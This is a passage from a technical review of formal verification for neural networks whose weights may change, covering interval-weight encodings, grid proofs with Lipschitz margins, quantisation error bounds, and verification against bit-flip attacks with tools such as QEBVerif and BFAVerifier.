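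Negative values need a case split. If h is negative, the larger weight gives the smaller product, so w·h runs from u·h to l·h. One extra 0-or-1 variable for the sign of h encodes which order applies. A ReLU network needs this variable only for raw inputs that can be negative, while an identity network may need one at every hidden neuron. Shifting the inputs to make them all positive doesn't avoid the split, because it adds a constant multiple of each weight to the bias, so each weight then occurs twice.

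The mathematics behind this is older than neural network verification. Horáček, Hladík and Černý (2016), in *Interval Linear Algebra and Computational Complexity*, describe the Oettli–Prager theorem, which covers systems of equations A·x = b whose coefficients lie in intervals. A vector x solves some system in the range exactly when

|A_c·x − b_c| ≤ Δ·|x| + δ,

where A_c and b_c are the midpoints of the intervals and Δ and δ are their half-widths. If x has no negative entries, |x| is x, and the condition turns into linear inequalities like those above. For mixed signs, Horáček and colleagues use the same kind of split and solve a linear program for each combination of signs. The number of combinations can matter. Deciding whether a range of matrices contains a singular one, for which they use this method, is NP-complete.

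If the argument is right, the fault question for a box of single-use weights is in NP, as is the question for one fixed network. This would also settle a related case that Wurm leaves open, in which a fault corrupts one parameter used by only one connection.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, arrived at a linear encoding of this kind for a different purpose. They wanted to shrink a large network by merging neurons, and they gave the merged neurons interval weights that cover the originals. Merging two pairs of neurons joined by weights 7, 10, 8 and 11, for example, gives one connection with the interval from 14 to 22. The limits are twice 7 and twice 11, because the merged neuron stands in for two neurons that both contributed to the sum. For a neuron with output y, their constraints are

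Σ l·h + b_l ≤ y, 0 ≤ y, y ≤ Σ u·h + b_u + M·q, y ≤ M·(1 − q),

where b_l and b_u are the limits on the bias, M is a number at least as large as any value the neuron can take, and q is the usual on/off variable, here 0 for active and 1 for inactive. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state that these constraints describe each layer exactly. That holds for non-negative h, but their formula has no sign split for the inputs. With a weight between 0.8 and 1.2, a bias of 2 and an input of −1, the neuron's value should lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The constraints instead require y to be at least 1.2 and either at most 0.8 or equal to 0. Nothing satisfies them, so a verifier could report "unsatisfiable" when a counterexample exists.

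Linear constraints don't guarantee a fast answer either. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal gave Gurobi an aircraft network without merging any neurons, and it did not return a result. Merging neurons made the problem solvable but widened the computed output range. Across 30 random mergings at each size, the upper limit of that range depended heavily on which neurons they merged, varying by a factor of two at the coarsest setting.

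### Where sharing comes from

The single-use argument fails when the same unknown weight multiplies two different unknown values. Convolutional networks reuse weights this way because they apply one small filter at many positions of an image. Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every time step, so a weight can be multiplied by itself.

A fully connected network also shares weights when the property compares several inputs, because the check needs a copy of the network for each input. For example, if f(x) = w·x with w between 0.8 and 1.2, a larger positive input gives a larger output for every w in the range. But the linear encoding would let each copy have its own weight. The solver could then use 1.2 for the input 0.9 and 0.8 for the input 1, get outputs of 1.08 and 0.8, and report a false violation. The same problem arises with a condition on the average score over a dataset, which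 uses every weight once per example.

With shared weights, the linear encoding is a sound abstraction, but it is not exact because it allows combinations that no single network can produce.

The shape of the update set also affects how hard the check is. Wurm points out that if linear constraints can link the weights, his theorem holds even when the network uses each weight only once, because a constraint such as w₁ = w₂ makes two weights act as one shared weight. The easy case therefore requires a box, in which every weight varies independently.

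By this test, one of the checks that Murthy and colleagues gave to dReal is easier than it looks from its formula. In their domain-wide label check, only one of the two copies of the network has unknown weights, so each unknown weight occurs only once. The inputs, an athlete's height and body weight, are also positive, and a label check can leave out the sigmoid, so for the ReLU network the check is a MILP with six ReLUs, three in each copy. Exempting inputs near the decision boundary only adds a linear constraint on the old network's sum.

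### Random changes to the weights

The on/off patterns remain even when the arithmetic is linear. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that a small random update can't be relied on in general to make a hard network easy to verify. The difficulty therefore doesn't always depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which such an update would destroy.

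In Soltanalian's model, an adversary picks a network, and random Gaussian noise changes every weight and bias before the verifier receives them. The verifier must then decide whether the output of this fixed, noisy network stays below a threshold for every input in a box. Soltanalian shows that no sound and complete verifier can do this in expected polynomial time for every starting network unless NP ⊆ BPP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms with a small chance of error could solve every NP problem. Few researchers believe this inclusion holds. The result applies even to networks with one hidden layer whose neurons each take at most three inputs, with starting weights between −1 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 2^−11 (about 0.0005).

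The proof turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network with four ReLUs per clause, plus one inactive ReLU. The network's highest output is (m − k)/3, where k is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. It is NP-hard to tell formulas with k = 0 from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The highest output is m/3 for the first kind and at most 3m/10 for the second. Soltanalian puts the threshold halfway between these values, which leaves a gap of m/60 on either side. The gap and the combined effect of the noise both grow with the network, but the noise grows by less per clause, and it flips the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for the noisy networks would therefore solve the original logical problem.

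This result depends on an adversary choosing the network. Soltanalian doesn't claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify, or that noise never helps a particular verifier.

### Changing one layer at fixed inputs

Unknown weights are easy to handle if the values they multiply are known. Goldberger and colleagues use this by fixing a finite list of inputs and changing only one layer. For each input, the values entering that layer are then constant, so the layer's sums are linear in the weight changes. The later layers have fixed weights, so the whole problem becomes an ordinary verification query with the weight changes as its inputs.

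If only the first layer of their small example can change, the first output for the input (3, 4) is

ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) − ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2),

and no product of unknowns is left. Several fixed inputs require several copies of the network, and these copies share the weight changes. That is harmless, because each change still multiplies a constant.

Changing the output layer is easier still, since no ReLUs follow it. In the example, the hidden values for (3, 4) are 0 and 2, and the outputs are −2 and 2. Suppose the first output should be at least as large as the second. With changes w₃ and w₄ on the two weights that matter, the requirement is

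2(−1 + w₃) ≥ 2(1 + w₄), or w₃ − w₄ ≥ 2.

The solution that minimizes the largest change to any one weight is w₃ = 1 and w₄ = −1. A linear program finds such solutions for much larger layers.

Goldberger and colleagues applied this to a classifier of handwritten digits with 150 hidden neurons. Its makers had trained it to give unexpected labels to 100 secret images, called watermarks, that let an owner recognise a stolen copy. Removing a single watermark required changing some output-layer weight by 0.30 to 0.38, depending on the image. Because these are exact minima, all 100 watermarks survive any update that changes every output-layer weight by less than the smallest of them, about 0.3, and leaves the other layers fixed. Removing all the watermarks at once required a change of 2.18 and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 97% to about 5%.

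The method gives no such guarantee over a continuous region of inputs. Goldberger and colleagues tried to repair an aircraft network that violated one of its properties. They corrected the network at a known counterexample, ran a verifier, added any new counterexample to the list of inputs to correct, and repeated the process. They stopped after several days, when the verifier was still working on the third modified network.

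*Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extends the approach to several layers. Its tool, 3M-DNN, chooses new values for a layer in the middle of the network, which splits the problem into parts that each have known inputs and need a change to only one layer. In a toy network, changing two layers reduced the total change from 2.21 to 2.11. But there are infinitely many values to choose from, so 3M-DNN searches heuristically until it reaches a time limit and returns the smallest change it found, which may not be the smallest possible.

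Sotoudeh and Thakur's provable repair (2021) also works on one layer at a time. Wurm observes that such repair tools search over real-valued weights and round the result afterwards, which changes the problem they are solving. Finding real-valued weights that make a property hold for every input in a region belongs to a class above ∃ℝ, in which a "for all" follows the "there exists". If the changed weights can take only finitely many values, the problem is in the polynomial hierarchy, the family of classes built on NP. Once the solver has chosen the values, every weight is a constant and the remaining check is linear apart from the ReLUs.

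## Replacing continuous weights by a finite grid with a margin

If a weight can take any value between 0.8 and 1.2, a solver has to treat it as an unknown real number, which leads to products of unknowns. If the weight can only be 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2, the solver can try each value as a constant. Checking those five values doesn't by itself prove anything about 0.83. But if the score at 0.8 is inside its limit by more than the score can change between 0.8 and 0.83, then 0.83 is safe too.

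### The theorem and its proof

Let U be the update set and X the set of inputs, and let the property be that the score f(x; θ) never exceeds a limit c. The engineer chooses a finite list of parameter vectors, called the grid, and needs two numbers:

- ρ, such that every θ in U is within distance ρ of some grid point;
- L, a parameter-space Lipschitz bound, such that moving from a grid point g to any θ in U within ρ of it changes f(x; θ) by at most L times the distance, for every x in X.

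Suppose every grid point satisfies the property with slack L·ρ, so that f(x; g) ≤ c − L·ρ for every g in the grid and every x in X. Then f(x; θ) ≤ c for every θ in U and every x in X.

To prove this, take any θ in U and any x in X. Some grid point g is within ρ of θ, so

f(x; θ) ≤ f(x; g) + L·ρ ≤ (c − L·ρ) + L·ρ = c.

The first inequality follows from the Lipschitz bound, and the second follows from the check at g. L and ρ must use the same measure of distance. If ρ limits the change in each weight, L must account for all the weights changing by up to ρ at once.

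If L is only an estimate, such as the steepest slope found at sampled networks, the first inequality may be false. The grid points are still safe, but the score could exceed the limit between them. If L holds on only part of U, the proof covers only that part. If L comes from a bound on slopes, that bound must hold along the entire line segment from g to θ. Finding a valid L for a real network is a separate problem.

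Wurm gives an example where every grid point passes and a point between them fails. The unknown in his example is a backdoor trigger, a pattern an attacker writes into the input, but the same thing can happen with weights. A small network outputs 1 if the trigger value is 0 or 1, and 0 if it is ½. If the output must be at least ½, the grid points 0 and 1 both pass with a margin of ½. But the output can change at a rate of up to 4, and the midpoint is ½ away from the grid, so the theorem would require a margin of 2.

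### The two-weight network on a grid

In the earlier example, f(x) = v·ReLU(w·x), with x between 0 and 1, both weights between 0.8 and 1.2, and a limit of 1.5. The highest output is w·v. With levels 0.1 apart, each weight has five possible values, which gives 25 grid points. Rounding to the nearest level moves a weight by at most 0.05. Each weight multiplies a number no larger than 1.2, so rounding both can change the output by at most

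1.2 × 0.05 + 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.12.

In the theorem's terms, L is 2.4 and ρ is 0.05, so every grid point must meet a stricter limit of 1.38. Twenty-four points do, but w = v = 1.2 gives 1.44. This failure is a false alarm, because the original limit of 1.5 holds everywhere in the update set.

A spacing of 0.05 gives nine levels per weight and 81 grid points. Rounding can now change the output by only 0.06, so the stricter limit is 1.44. The grid point at w = v = 1.2 just meets it, and the proof succeeds.

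The gap between the limit and the true worst-case score determines how fine the grid must be. If the score stays at least m below the limit throughout U, then it does so at every grid point in U, and the proof succeeds once L·ρ ≤ m. Here m is 1.5 − 1.44 = 0.06, so ρ must be at most 0.025. If the limit were 1.44, the property would still hold, but we could not prove it with this L and any finite grid.

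A grid point in U with a score above 1.5 would be a real counterexample. A score between the stricter limit and 1.5 leaves open whether any point in U scores above 1.5.

The position of the grid points also matters. Suppose the engineer divides each weight's range into four equal parts and uses their midpoints, 0.85, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.15. Every weight is still within 0.05 of a grid value, but the grid now has only 16 points. The highest output on this grid is 1.15² = 1.3225, which is under 1.38, so the check succeeds, whereas it failed with the 25-point grid.

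A single grid point, w = v = 1, is enough to verify the limit of 1.5, as in the earlier Lipschitz check, which raised a false alarm when the limit was 1.45. Four points, with each weight at 0.9 or 1.1, are just enough to verify the limit of 1.45, because 1.1² + 2.4 × 0.1 = 1.45. Adding grid points therefore makes up for some of the imprecision of a single Lipschitz bound, but requires more checks.

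### Searching the grid without listing it

Nine levels for each of the 13 parameters in the athlete network give 9^13, or about 2.5 × 10^12, grid points. A computer checking a million points per second would need about a month. With 240 weights, the grid would have about 10^229 points.

Nine levels may also be too few. L usually grows with the number of weights, because each weight can add to the change in score. If each of 13 weights could change the score at a rate of 1.2, L would be 15.6. With the same ranges and margin of 0.06, an evenly spaced grid that includes the endpoints would need 53 levels per weight, or about 2.6 × 10^22 points.

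A solver can avoid listing the points by treating the bits of each weight as Boolean unknowns. Nine levels need four bits:

w = 0.8 + 0.05·(8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀),

where the number in brackets can be at most 8. Thirteen weights then need 52 Boolean unknowns, and 240 weights need 960.

The bits also remove the products that made continuous weights difficult. Multiplying w by a neuron's value h produces terms such as b₃·h. If h is between 0 and a known number M, the product p = b·h is exactly described by

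0 ≤ p ≤ M·b and h − M·(1 − b) ≤ p ≤ h.

If b is 0, these constraints force p to be 0, and if b is 1, they force p to equal h. The constraints are all linear, so checking the grid for a ReLU network is a MILP. This works even if several connections share a weight, because they can share its bits. Wurm's theorem rules out a general MILP encoding of polynomial size for the exact question, but the grid check doesn't contradict it because the check can be inconclusive.

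In the 81-point example, the solver looks for an output above 1.44. It might first set b₃ to 0 for w, which makes w at most 1.15 and the output at most 1.15 × 1.2 = 1.38. This rules out 72 points. If b₃ is 1, w must be 1.2, and setting b₃ to 0 for v rules out another eight points in the same way. The only point left is w = v = 1.2, whose output is exactly 1.44, so no violation exists. The solver examines three cases instead of 81. On a larger network it may not find such useful bounds, and the search can still take exponential time.

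Another way to save work is to start with a coarse grid and refine it only where the check fails. On the 25-point grid, the only failure is at w = v = 1.2, which covers updates with both weights between 1.15 and 1.2. A new grid point at the center of this region, w = v = 1.175, is within 0.025 of all these updates. Its output is about 1.381, below the stricter limit of 1.44 that applies at this distance. The proof therefore takes 26 checks instead of 81. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a literature review, describes a similar loop for simplified networks. A verifier tests each counterexample on the original network and refines the simplified one only if the counterexample is false or the result is inconclusive.

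Refining a cell along every weight runs into the same exponential growth as splitting the ranges of real-valued weights. An engineer can limit this growth by allowing updates in only a few fixed directions, for instance

θ' = θ + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃,

where the d's are fixed lists of weight changes and the a's are unknown numbers. Nine levels for each a give 729 points, however many weights the network has. If someone plans to blend an old network with a fine-tuned one in an unknown ratio, a single direction is enough. The proof doesn't cover any other update.

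### Two kinds of quantisation margin

The theorem needs a margin because real-valued weights can fall between grid points. If a device can store only the grid values, and every update stays among them, no networks lie between the grid points. On a device that stores weights in steps of 0.1, the 25 networks would be the whole update set, and with exact arithmetic all of them would meet the original limit of 1.5.

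An engineer can use a margin in the *output* to carry a proof from a real-valued network to its rounded version. Suppose that, on every input in X, the real-valued network's score stays at least m below its limit and rounding changes the score by less than m. Then the rounded network is also safe. The same argument can carry a proof from the rounded network to the real-valued one. A classifier needs a larger margin, because the winning output can fall while another rises. If each output can change by up to ε, the winner must lead by more than 2ε.

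A different margin applies to the stored weights. With F bits after the binary point, a device stores a weight w as the integer nearest to 2^F·w. An update has no effect on the device if every weight and bias still rounds to the same integer. For F = 2, the levels are 0.25 apart, and the device stores 1.2 as 5, which represents 1.25. It also stores any weight between 1.125 and 1.375 as 5, so the original weight can fall by almost 0.075 or rise by almost 0.175 without changing the stored integer.

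In that case an old proof about the stored network remains valid, although a proof about the real-valued network does not carry over in this way. The engineer only has to compare the two lists of integers, without a solver or a Lipschitz bound, as long as the rest of the arithmetic is unchanged. Some quantisation schemes choose the spacing from the largest weight, so changing that weight can change how the device stores all the others.

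Few updates to a large network will pass this test. Suppose an update moves each of 12,500 weights by 1% of the spacing, and the weights are at random positions between the levels. About 125 of them will round to a new integer, and the chance that none does is about 3 × 10^−55. An update that does pass leaves the deployed network unchanged. Small updates can add up if the training program keeps a precise copy of the weights, so the engineer has to compare each new version with the integers in the original proof.

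### Evidence that rounding can break a proof

Devices often round the values passed between layers as well as the weights. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) gives a small network whose weights are all exact when stored with one, two or three bits after the binary point, so changing the precision leaves the weights the same but changes how the device rounds intermediate results. For inputs within 1 of 1.5, the network always gives the same label with one bit or three bits, but the label can change with two, so extra precision can make a safe network unsafe. A margin based only on changes in the weights would miss this failure because the weights have no rounding error.

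To measure how often this happens, Giacobbe and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 890 neurons, counting its 784 inputs. They rounded it to between 6 and 10 bits and translated the device's arithmetic exactly into bit-vector formulas, with fixed weights and an unknown input. For each of 300 test images, the solver checked whether changing each pixel by at most one or two grey levels could change the label. They compared the answers with Reluplex's for the real-valued network. The percentages below cover the 244 images for which every check finished.

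| Bits | Real-valued network robust, rounded network not | Rounded network robust, real-valued network not | Median solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 18 min |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8 h 58 min |

The second column counts the proofs that rounding broke, 61 at 6 bits. An ordinary test would probably have found most of these failures too. The 6-bit network labelled only 73.4% of the images correctly, and its robust accuracy was 69.7%. These figures suggest that the count includes images the rounded network mislabels even when no pixels are changed. If so, at least 52 of the 61 are of that kind.

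The single broken proof at 10 bits is harder to detect by testing, because this network's accuracy was 95.5%, slightly above the original's 94.7%.

A second experiment shows a similar problem with a fairness property. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores, from 0 to 100, and used the solver to find the largest possible difference in predicted scores between two students who were identical except for gender. The limit they could prove was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits. The average error was about the same, 4.59% at 10 bits and 4.46% at 6 bits, so measuring only the error would not have revealed the change.

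The solver times show that exact checking is slow even with fixed weights. Only one of the four SMT solvers, Boolector, could handle the 6-bit digit classifier, and its solving time depended on how the formula grouped long sums. When the terms were added from left to right, Boolector took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes at 6 bits and ran past the 16-hour limit at every higher precision. The times in the table come from splitting each sum repeatedly into equal halves. On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, the solver proved robustness for 99% of the tested images at 6 bits, but timed out on every image at 7 bits.

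*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) reduces the size of such formulas by first computing a range for every variable. For example, a sum of 64 products of 8-bit numbers may need 22 bits, but 8 bits are enough if the ranges show that the sum stays between −100 and 100. The method also removes ReLU cases that the ranges rule out. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022) state in *QEBVerif* that later methods based on integer programming are faster still.

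### Bounding the difference that rounding makes

QEBVerif compares a real-valued network with its rounded version, which uses low precision for both weights and hidden values. For every input in a region, it tries to prove that the two outputs differ by less than a chosen ε. An engineer needs this bound to transfer an existing proof with an output margin to the rounded network.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and one output. For the inputs 0.6 and 0.4, the first hidden neuron computes 1.2 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. The second is inactive, so the output is 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.192. The rounded network stores the inputs as 9 and 6 and the first neuron's weights as 5 and −1. After rescaling, that neuron's value is (5 × 9 − 6)/16 = 2.4375, which the device rounds to 2, representing 0.5. The output weight of 0.3 becomes 0.25, so the output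 is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

The error of 0.067 is the largest in the region that Zhang and colleagues consider. If only the weights were rounded, the error would be at most about 0.044. A proof with an output margin of 0.05 would still hold in that case, but the margin would be too small if the device also rounded the hidden values.

One could compute the range of each network's output and subtract the two ranges, but the result is often much too wide, because subtraction treats the two outputs as independent. QEBVerif instead follows the difference through the layers. If a weight changes from w to w̃ and the value it multiplies from h to h̃, then

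w̃·h̃ − w·h = w̃·(h̃ − h) + (w̃ − w)·h.

The first term carries forward the error from earlier layers and the second adds the error from this weight. QEBVerif also adds half a rounding step at each hidden neuron. If the resulting bound is too wide to prove the property, QEBVerif encodes both networks as a MILP and looks for an input where they differ by at least ε.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 2,700 tasks, each with a one-hour limit, using one aircraft network and four networks that classify digits, each rounded to 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits. The fast first stage proved 60.19% of the tasks. Adding the MILP stage raised the share of settled tasks to 85.67%, and giving the MILP solver the difference bounds from the first stage raised it to 88.59%.

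The first stage proved fewer tasks at very low precision. On the aircraft network, with the smallest input region, its more precise version proved all 25 tasks at 10 bits and none at 4 bits, because the allowances for rounding built up from layer to layer. On a network with 4,890 neurons and about four million parameters, the first stage proved 27 of 150 tasks at 8 bits and one at 4 bits, taking around five minutes per task. Some of the unproved bounds may be false, but Zhang and colleagues did not run the complete MILP stage on this network to check.

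For classifiers, these tests bound the change only in the output for the class the original network predicts. This doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same, because another output could rise above it. To preserve a robustness proof, an engineer has to bound the other outputs too, or directly bound the predicted class's lead over them.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the difference another way. It represents the possible values of each neuron as a centre plus noise terms, each between −1 and 1. Neurons can share noise terms, so errors from the same source can cancel. The method uses one noise term for both rounding and the clamping of values too large to store. It makes a single pass without refinement, so it leaves undecided any bound that this pass fails to prove.

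*SimCert* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee. According to *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026), it issues probabilistic certificates that a network compressed by quantisation or pruning (removing weights) behaves like the original. Each certificate applies to one fixed compressed network. To cover a set of updates, an engineer would have to repeat the comparison at every grid point or treat the stored bits as unknowns in the formula, a method that can also check for bit flips in memory.

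## Weights stored as bits: the BFAVerifier

A weight stored in eight bits can take only 256 values, so the number of possible networks is finite but far too large to list. Exact checking can be hard even for one of these networks, with all its weights fixed.

### The PSPACE-hardness result

In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) proved that checking the exact arithmetic of a quantised network is PSPACE-hard if the specification is a bit-vector formula. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, however long the computation takes. It includes NP, and most researchers expect it to be larger. The same check on an idealised network, with real-valued arithmetic and linear specifications, is in NP.

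The proof turns logical formulas with "for all" and "there exists" into networks. Take the statement "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true". One neuron outputs the constant string 01, which lists the two possible values of x. A second neuron passes on a free two-bit input, which lists the y chosen for each x. The specification requires exactly one of the two strings to have a 1 at each position, so that combining them bit by bit gives 11. The input 10 satisfies this, so the statement is true. If the statement began "there is a y such that for every x", y could not depend on x, so the second neuron could output only 00 or 11. Neither gives 11 when combined with 01, so that statement is false.

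With k "for all" variables, the strings need 2^k bits. But writing the number 2^k takes only about k binary digits, so a short problem description can specify a network whose neurons hold exponentially long strings. Deciding formulas of this kind is PSPACE-complete, so the network problem is at least as hard.

Researchers disagree about the source of the extra difficulty. Henzinger and colleagues attribute it to the quantised network, because a bit-vector specification on its own is only an NP problem. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, attribute it to the specification language, which can express more than linear constraints. Their results suggest that neither explanation is enough by itself. They show that the problem stays NP-complete, even with bit-vector specifications, if the network already stores its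 weights at the given width, because an unsafe input is then short enough to serve as a certificate that a computer can check by running the network. The PSPACE proof needs both bitwise specifications and strings exponentially longer than the problem description.

The theorem therefore has little bearing on a network with 8-bit weights. The shape of the activation function is a more practical difficulty. An ordinary ReLU has two linear pieces, while one that rounds its output to eight bits is a staircase with up to 256 flat steps. Linear programming works well on the two pieces but becomes very inefficient on the staircase.

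### Faster bit-vector formulas

Henzinger and colleagues also made the exact check faster in practice. Two of their techniques, described earlier, use computed ranges to drop impossible activation cases and unneeded bits. The third reuses multiplications. If one connection computes 3·x and another computes 6·x, the second result is the first shifted left by one bit, so the formula needs only one multiplication.

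They tested these techniques on a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. The solver had to decide whether the label could change for each of 391 combinations of a test image and a limit on pixel changes. With the same underlying Boolean solver, it settled 115 using the earlier encoding by Giacobbe and colleagues and 318 using the new one. At the largest limit, four grey levels per pixel, the count rose from 1 to 54.

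The median time for a settled case fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, a factor of about 560. Henzinger and colleagues report a speed-up of more than three orders of magnitude, but that figure is relative to the old encoding running on a slower Boolean solver.

Nearly all of the gain came from dropping impossible activation cases. Without this technique, the solver settled only 88 problems, fewer than with none of the three techniques. It settled 315 without the reduced bit widths and 316 without the reused multiplications. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that these last two techniques add links between variables, which hinder the quick local search that the solver tries first.

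### Bit changes as parameter updates

The weights were constants in these experiments. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask whether changing a few stored bits can break a property. Their team, which includes the three developers of QEBVerif, built a tool called BFAVerifier. Each bit change gives a stored weight or bias a new value, so it is a parameter update, and the set of possible updates is finite.

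BFAVerifier models a device that rounds only the parameters. Each layer has its own step size, which for eight bits is the layer's largest absolute parameter divided by 127. The device stores each parameter as a whole number of steps and converts it back before use. The values passed between neurons keep full precision, so the activation functions are ordinary ReLUs rather than staircase functions.

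The stored integers use two's complement, in which the leftmost of eight bits counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the leftmost bit of 85, which is stored as 01010101, gives 85 − 128 = −43. If the step size is 0.01, the weight changes from 0.85 to −0.43.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, flipping one bit changes a network's prediction. The 4-bit network has two outputs and stores one output weight as the integer −1 (1111 in binary), with a step size of 1/7. For the input (1, 1), the outputs are 0 and −0.14, so the network predicts the first class. Flipping the leftmost bit changes the stored integer to 7 and the weight to 1. The outputs become 0 and 1, so the network predicts the second class.

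The number of candidate changes depends on whether all the changed bits belong to the same parameter. With K parameters of eight bits each, there are

K × [C(8,1) + … + C(8,k)]

ways to change up to k bits of one parameter, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. If the bits can be anywhere in the network, the number is C(8K,1) + … + C(8K,k). For a network with 129,900 parameters, the largest that Zhang and colleagues checked in full, the counts are as follows.

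| Bits changed | All in one parameter | Anywhere in the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 million | 1.04 million |
| Up to 2 | 4.68 million | 5.4 × 10^11 |
| Up to 4 | 21.0 million | 4.9 × 10^22 |

BFAVerifier handles the case in the middle column, where a single parameter changes. Checking each changed network separately with an ordinary verifier would take up to 21 million runs for one property.

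Because the list of updates is finite, the problem is easier in theory than Wurm's problem with real-valued weights. The changed bits and the on/off pattern of the ReLUs form a short certificate that a property fails. Zhang and colleagues classify the problem as NP-complete, even when the changes can affect several parameters.

### From changed bits to an interval

BFAVerifier saves work by replacing a parameter's possible values with intervals. Changing one bit of 85 can produce −43, 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93 or 117. BFAVerifier separates the negative values from the rest, leaving −43 alone and the interval from 21 to 117. Changing up to two bits can produce 36 values, and the intervals then run from −107 to −11 and from 5 to 125.

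BFAVerifier then treats the parameter as an unknown number in each of the two intervals in turn and tries to prove the property. If both proofs succeed, no change to that parameter within the bit limit can break the property. These two runs replace 36 separate runs, or 162 if up to four bits can change.

The intervals also contain values that no such bit change produces, such as 50 in the one-bit case. If one of these extra values is unsafe, or the bounds are too loose, the proof fails. BFAVerifier then halves the interval, shrinks each half to fit the possible values inside it, and tries again. In the worst case it checks single values, as the one-by-one method does. If the proof fails for an interval containing only one value, BFAVerifier stops and marks the parameter as unresolved.

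### Carrying the interval through a ReLU

BFAVerifier bounds the output using SymPoly, an abstraction that extends DeepPoly, which assumes fixed weights. DeepPoly gives each neuron a numeric lower and upper bound, plus two linear expressions in earlier neurons that bound its value from below and above. Substituting these expressions backwards through the layers gives bounds that depend only on the inputs. This preserves some of the relations between neurons that interval bound propagation loses.

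Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 2. DeepPoly bounds the output from above by the straight line

U(z) = (2/3)·(z + 1),

which joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. From below it uses either 0 or z, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Here that is L(z) = z.

Now suppose the next layer multiplies this output by an unknown weight w between a and b. SymPoly bounds the whole product w·ReLU(z) in one step:

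- if a ≥ 0, the product lies between a·L(z) and b·U(z);
- if b ≤ 0, it lies between a·U(z) and b·L(z);
- if a < 0 < b, it lies between a·U(z) and b·U(z).

These bounds are sound because a ReLU's output is never negative, which was also the basis of the earlier linear encoding for weights used once. In the first case, multiplying a ≤ w ≤ b by ReLU(z) keeps the order, so

a·L(z) ≤ a·ReLU(z) ≤ w·ReLU(z) ≤ b·ReLU(z) ≤ b·U(z).

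The outer inequalities hold because L and U bound the ReLU and a and b are nonnegative. Multiplying by a negative weight limit swaps the roles of L and U, which gives the other two cases.

Bounding the ReLU and the weight together gives SymPoly a tighter bound. If w is between 1 and 2 and z is −1, the true product of w and ReLU(z) is 0. DeepPoly's lower line puts the ReLU's output as low as −1, and multiplying that by the largest weight would give −2. Because the ReLU's true output cannot be negative, SymPoly can use the smallest weight for its lower bound, which gives −1.

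The third case is the loosest, so BFAVerifier separates negative values from the others at the start. Zhang and colleagues also give bounds for sigmoid and tanh units. An unknown bias only shifts the two linear expressions by its lower and upper limits.

Weights in the first layer multiply raw inputs, which can be negative. For an input x between −1 and 1 and a weight between 0.8 and 1.2, SymPoly bounds the product between two straight lines. From x = −1 to x = 1, the lower line rises from −1.2 to 0.8 and the upper line from −0.8 to 1.2. At x = 0 these lines allow values from −0.2 to 0.2, although the true product is 0. This looser bound lets SymPoly avoid the case split on the input's sign that an exact encoding would need.

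### The exact solver

The parameters that SymPoly cannot clear go to Gurobi in a single mixed-integer program. For each remaining parameter wᵢ, BFAVerifier lists every value vᵢⱼ that a permitted bit change could give it, and introduces a 0-or-1 variable dᵢⱼ for each value. The parameter in the program is then

wᵢ + Σⱼ (vᵢⱼ − wᵢ)·dᵢⱼ,

and one further constraint requires the sum of all the d's, over all the remaining parameters, to be 1. Exactly one parameter therefore changes, to exactly one of its listed values. Each d multiplies a neuron's value, and linear constraints like those for the grid can express such products exactly.

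Gurobi searches over the parameters, their changed values and the inputs together. If the program has no solution, the property holds under every permitted change. Otherwise, the solution gives an input and a bit change that violate the property. This second stage makes the method complete for ReLU networks, and the first stage keeps the program small by removing nearly all the parameters. For sigmoid and tanh networks, the method has only the first stage, so it leaves some cases undecided.

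Zhang and colleagues ran the first stage with a setting that accounts for floating-point error, but Gurobi's "no solution" answers are still subject to the rounding problem described earlier.

### What the experiments found

To measure how much time intervals save, Zhang and colleagues compared the first stage with running DeepPoly separately on every changed value. They used 28 digit classifiers and limits of one, two and four changed bits. For the 8-bit networks, the total time fell from about 488 GPU hours to 15, a factor of 33. For the 4-bit networks, it fell from 73 GPU hours to 14.

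The number of runs explains both results. Over the three limits, the one-by-one method needs 8 + 36 + 162 = 206 runs for an 8-bit parameter, while checking two intervals per limit takes six. A 4-bit parameter needs only 29 one-by-one runs because it has fewer possible values. To the two decimal places reported, BFAVerifier cleared every parameter that the one-by-one method cleared. Without the repeated halving, it would have missed up to 0.59% of the parameters.

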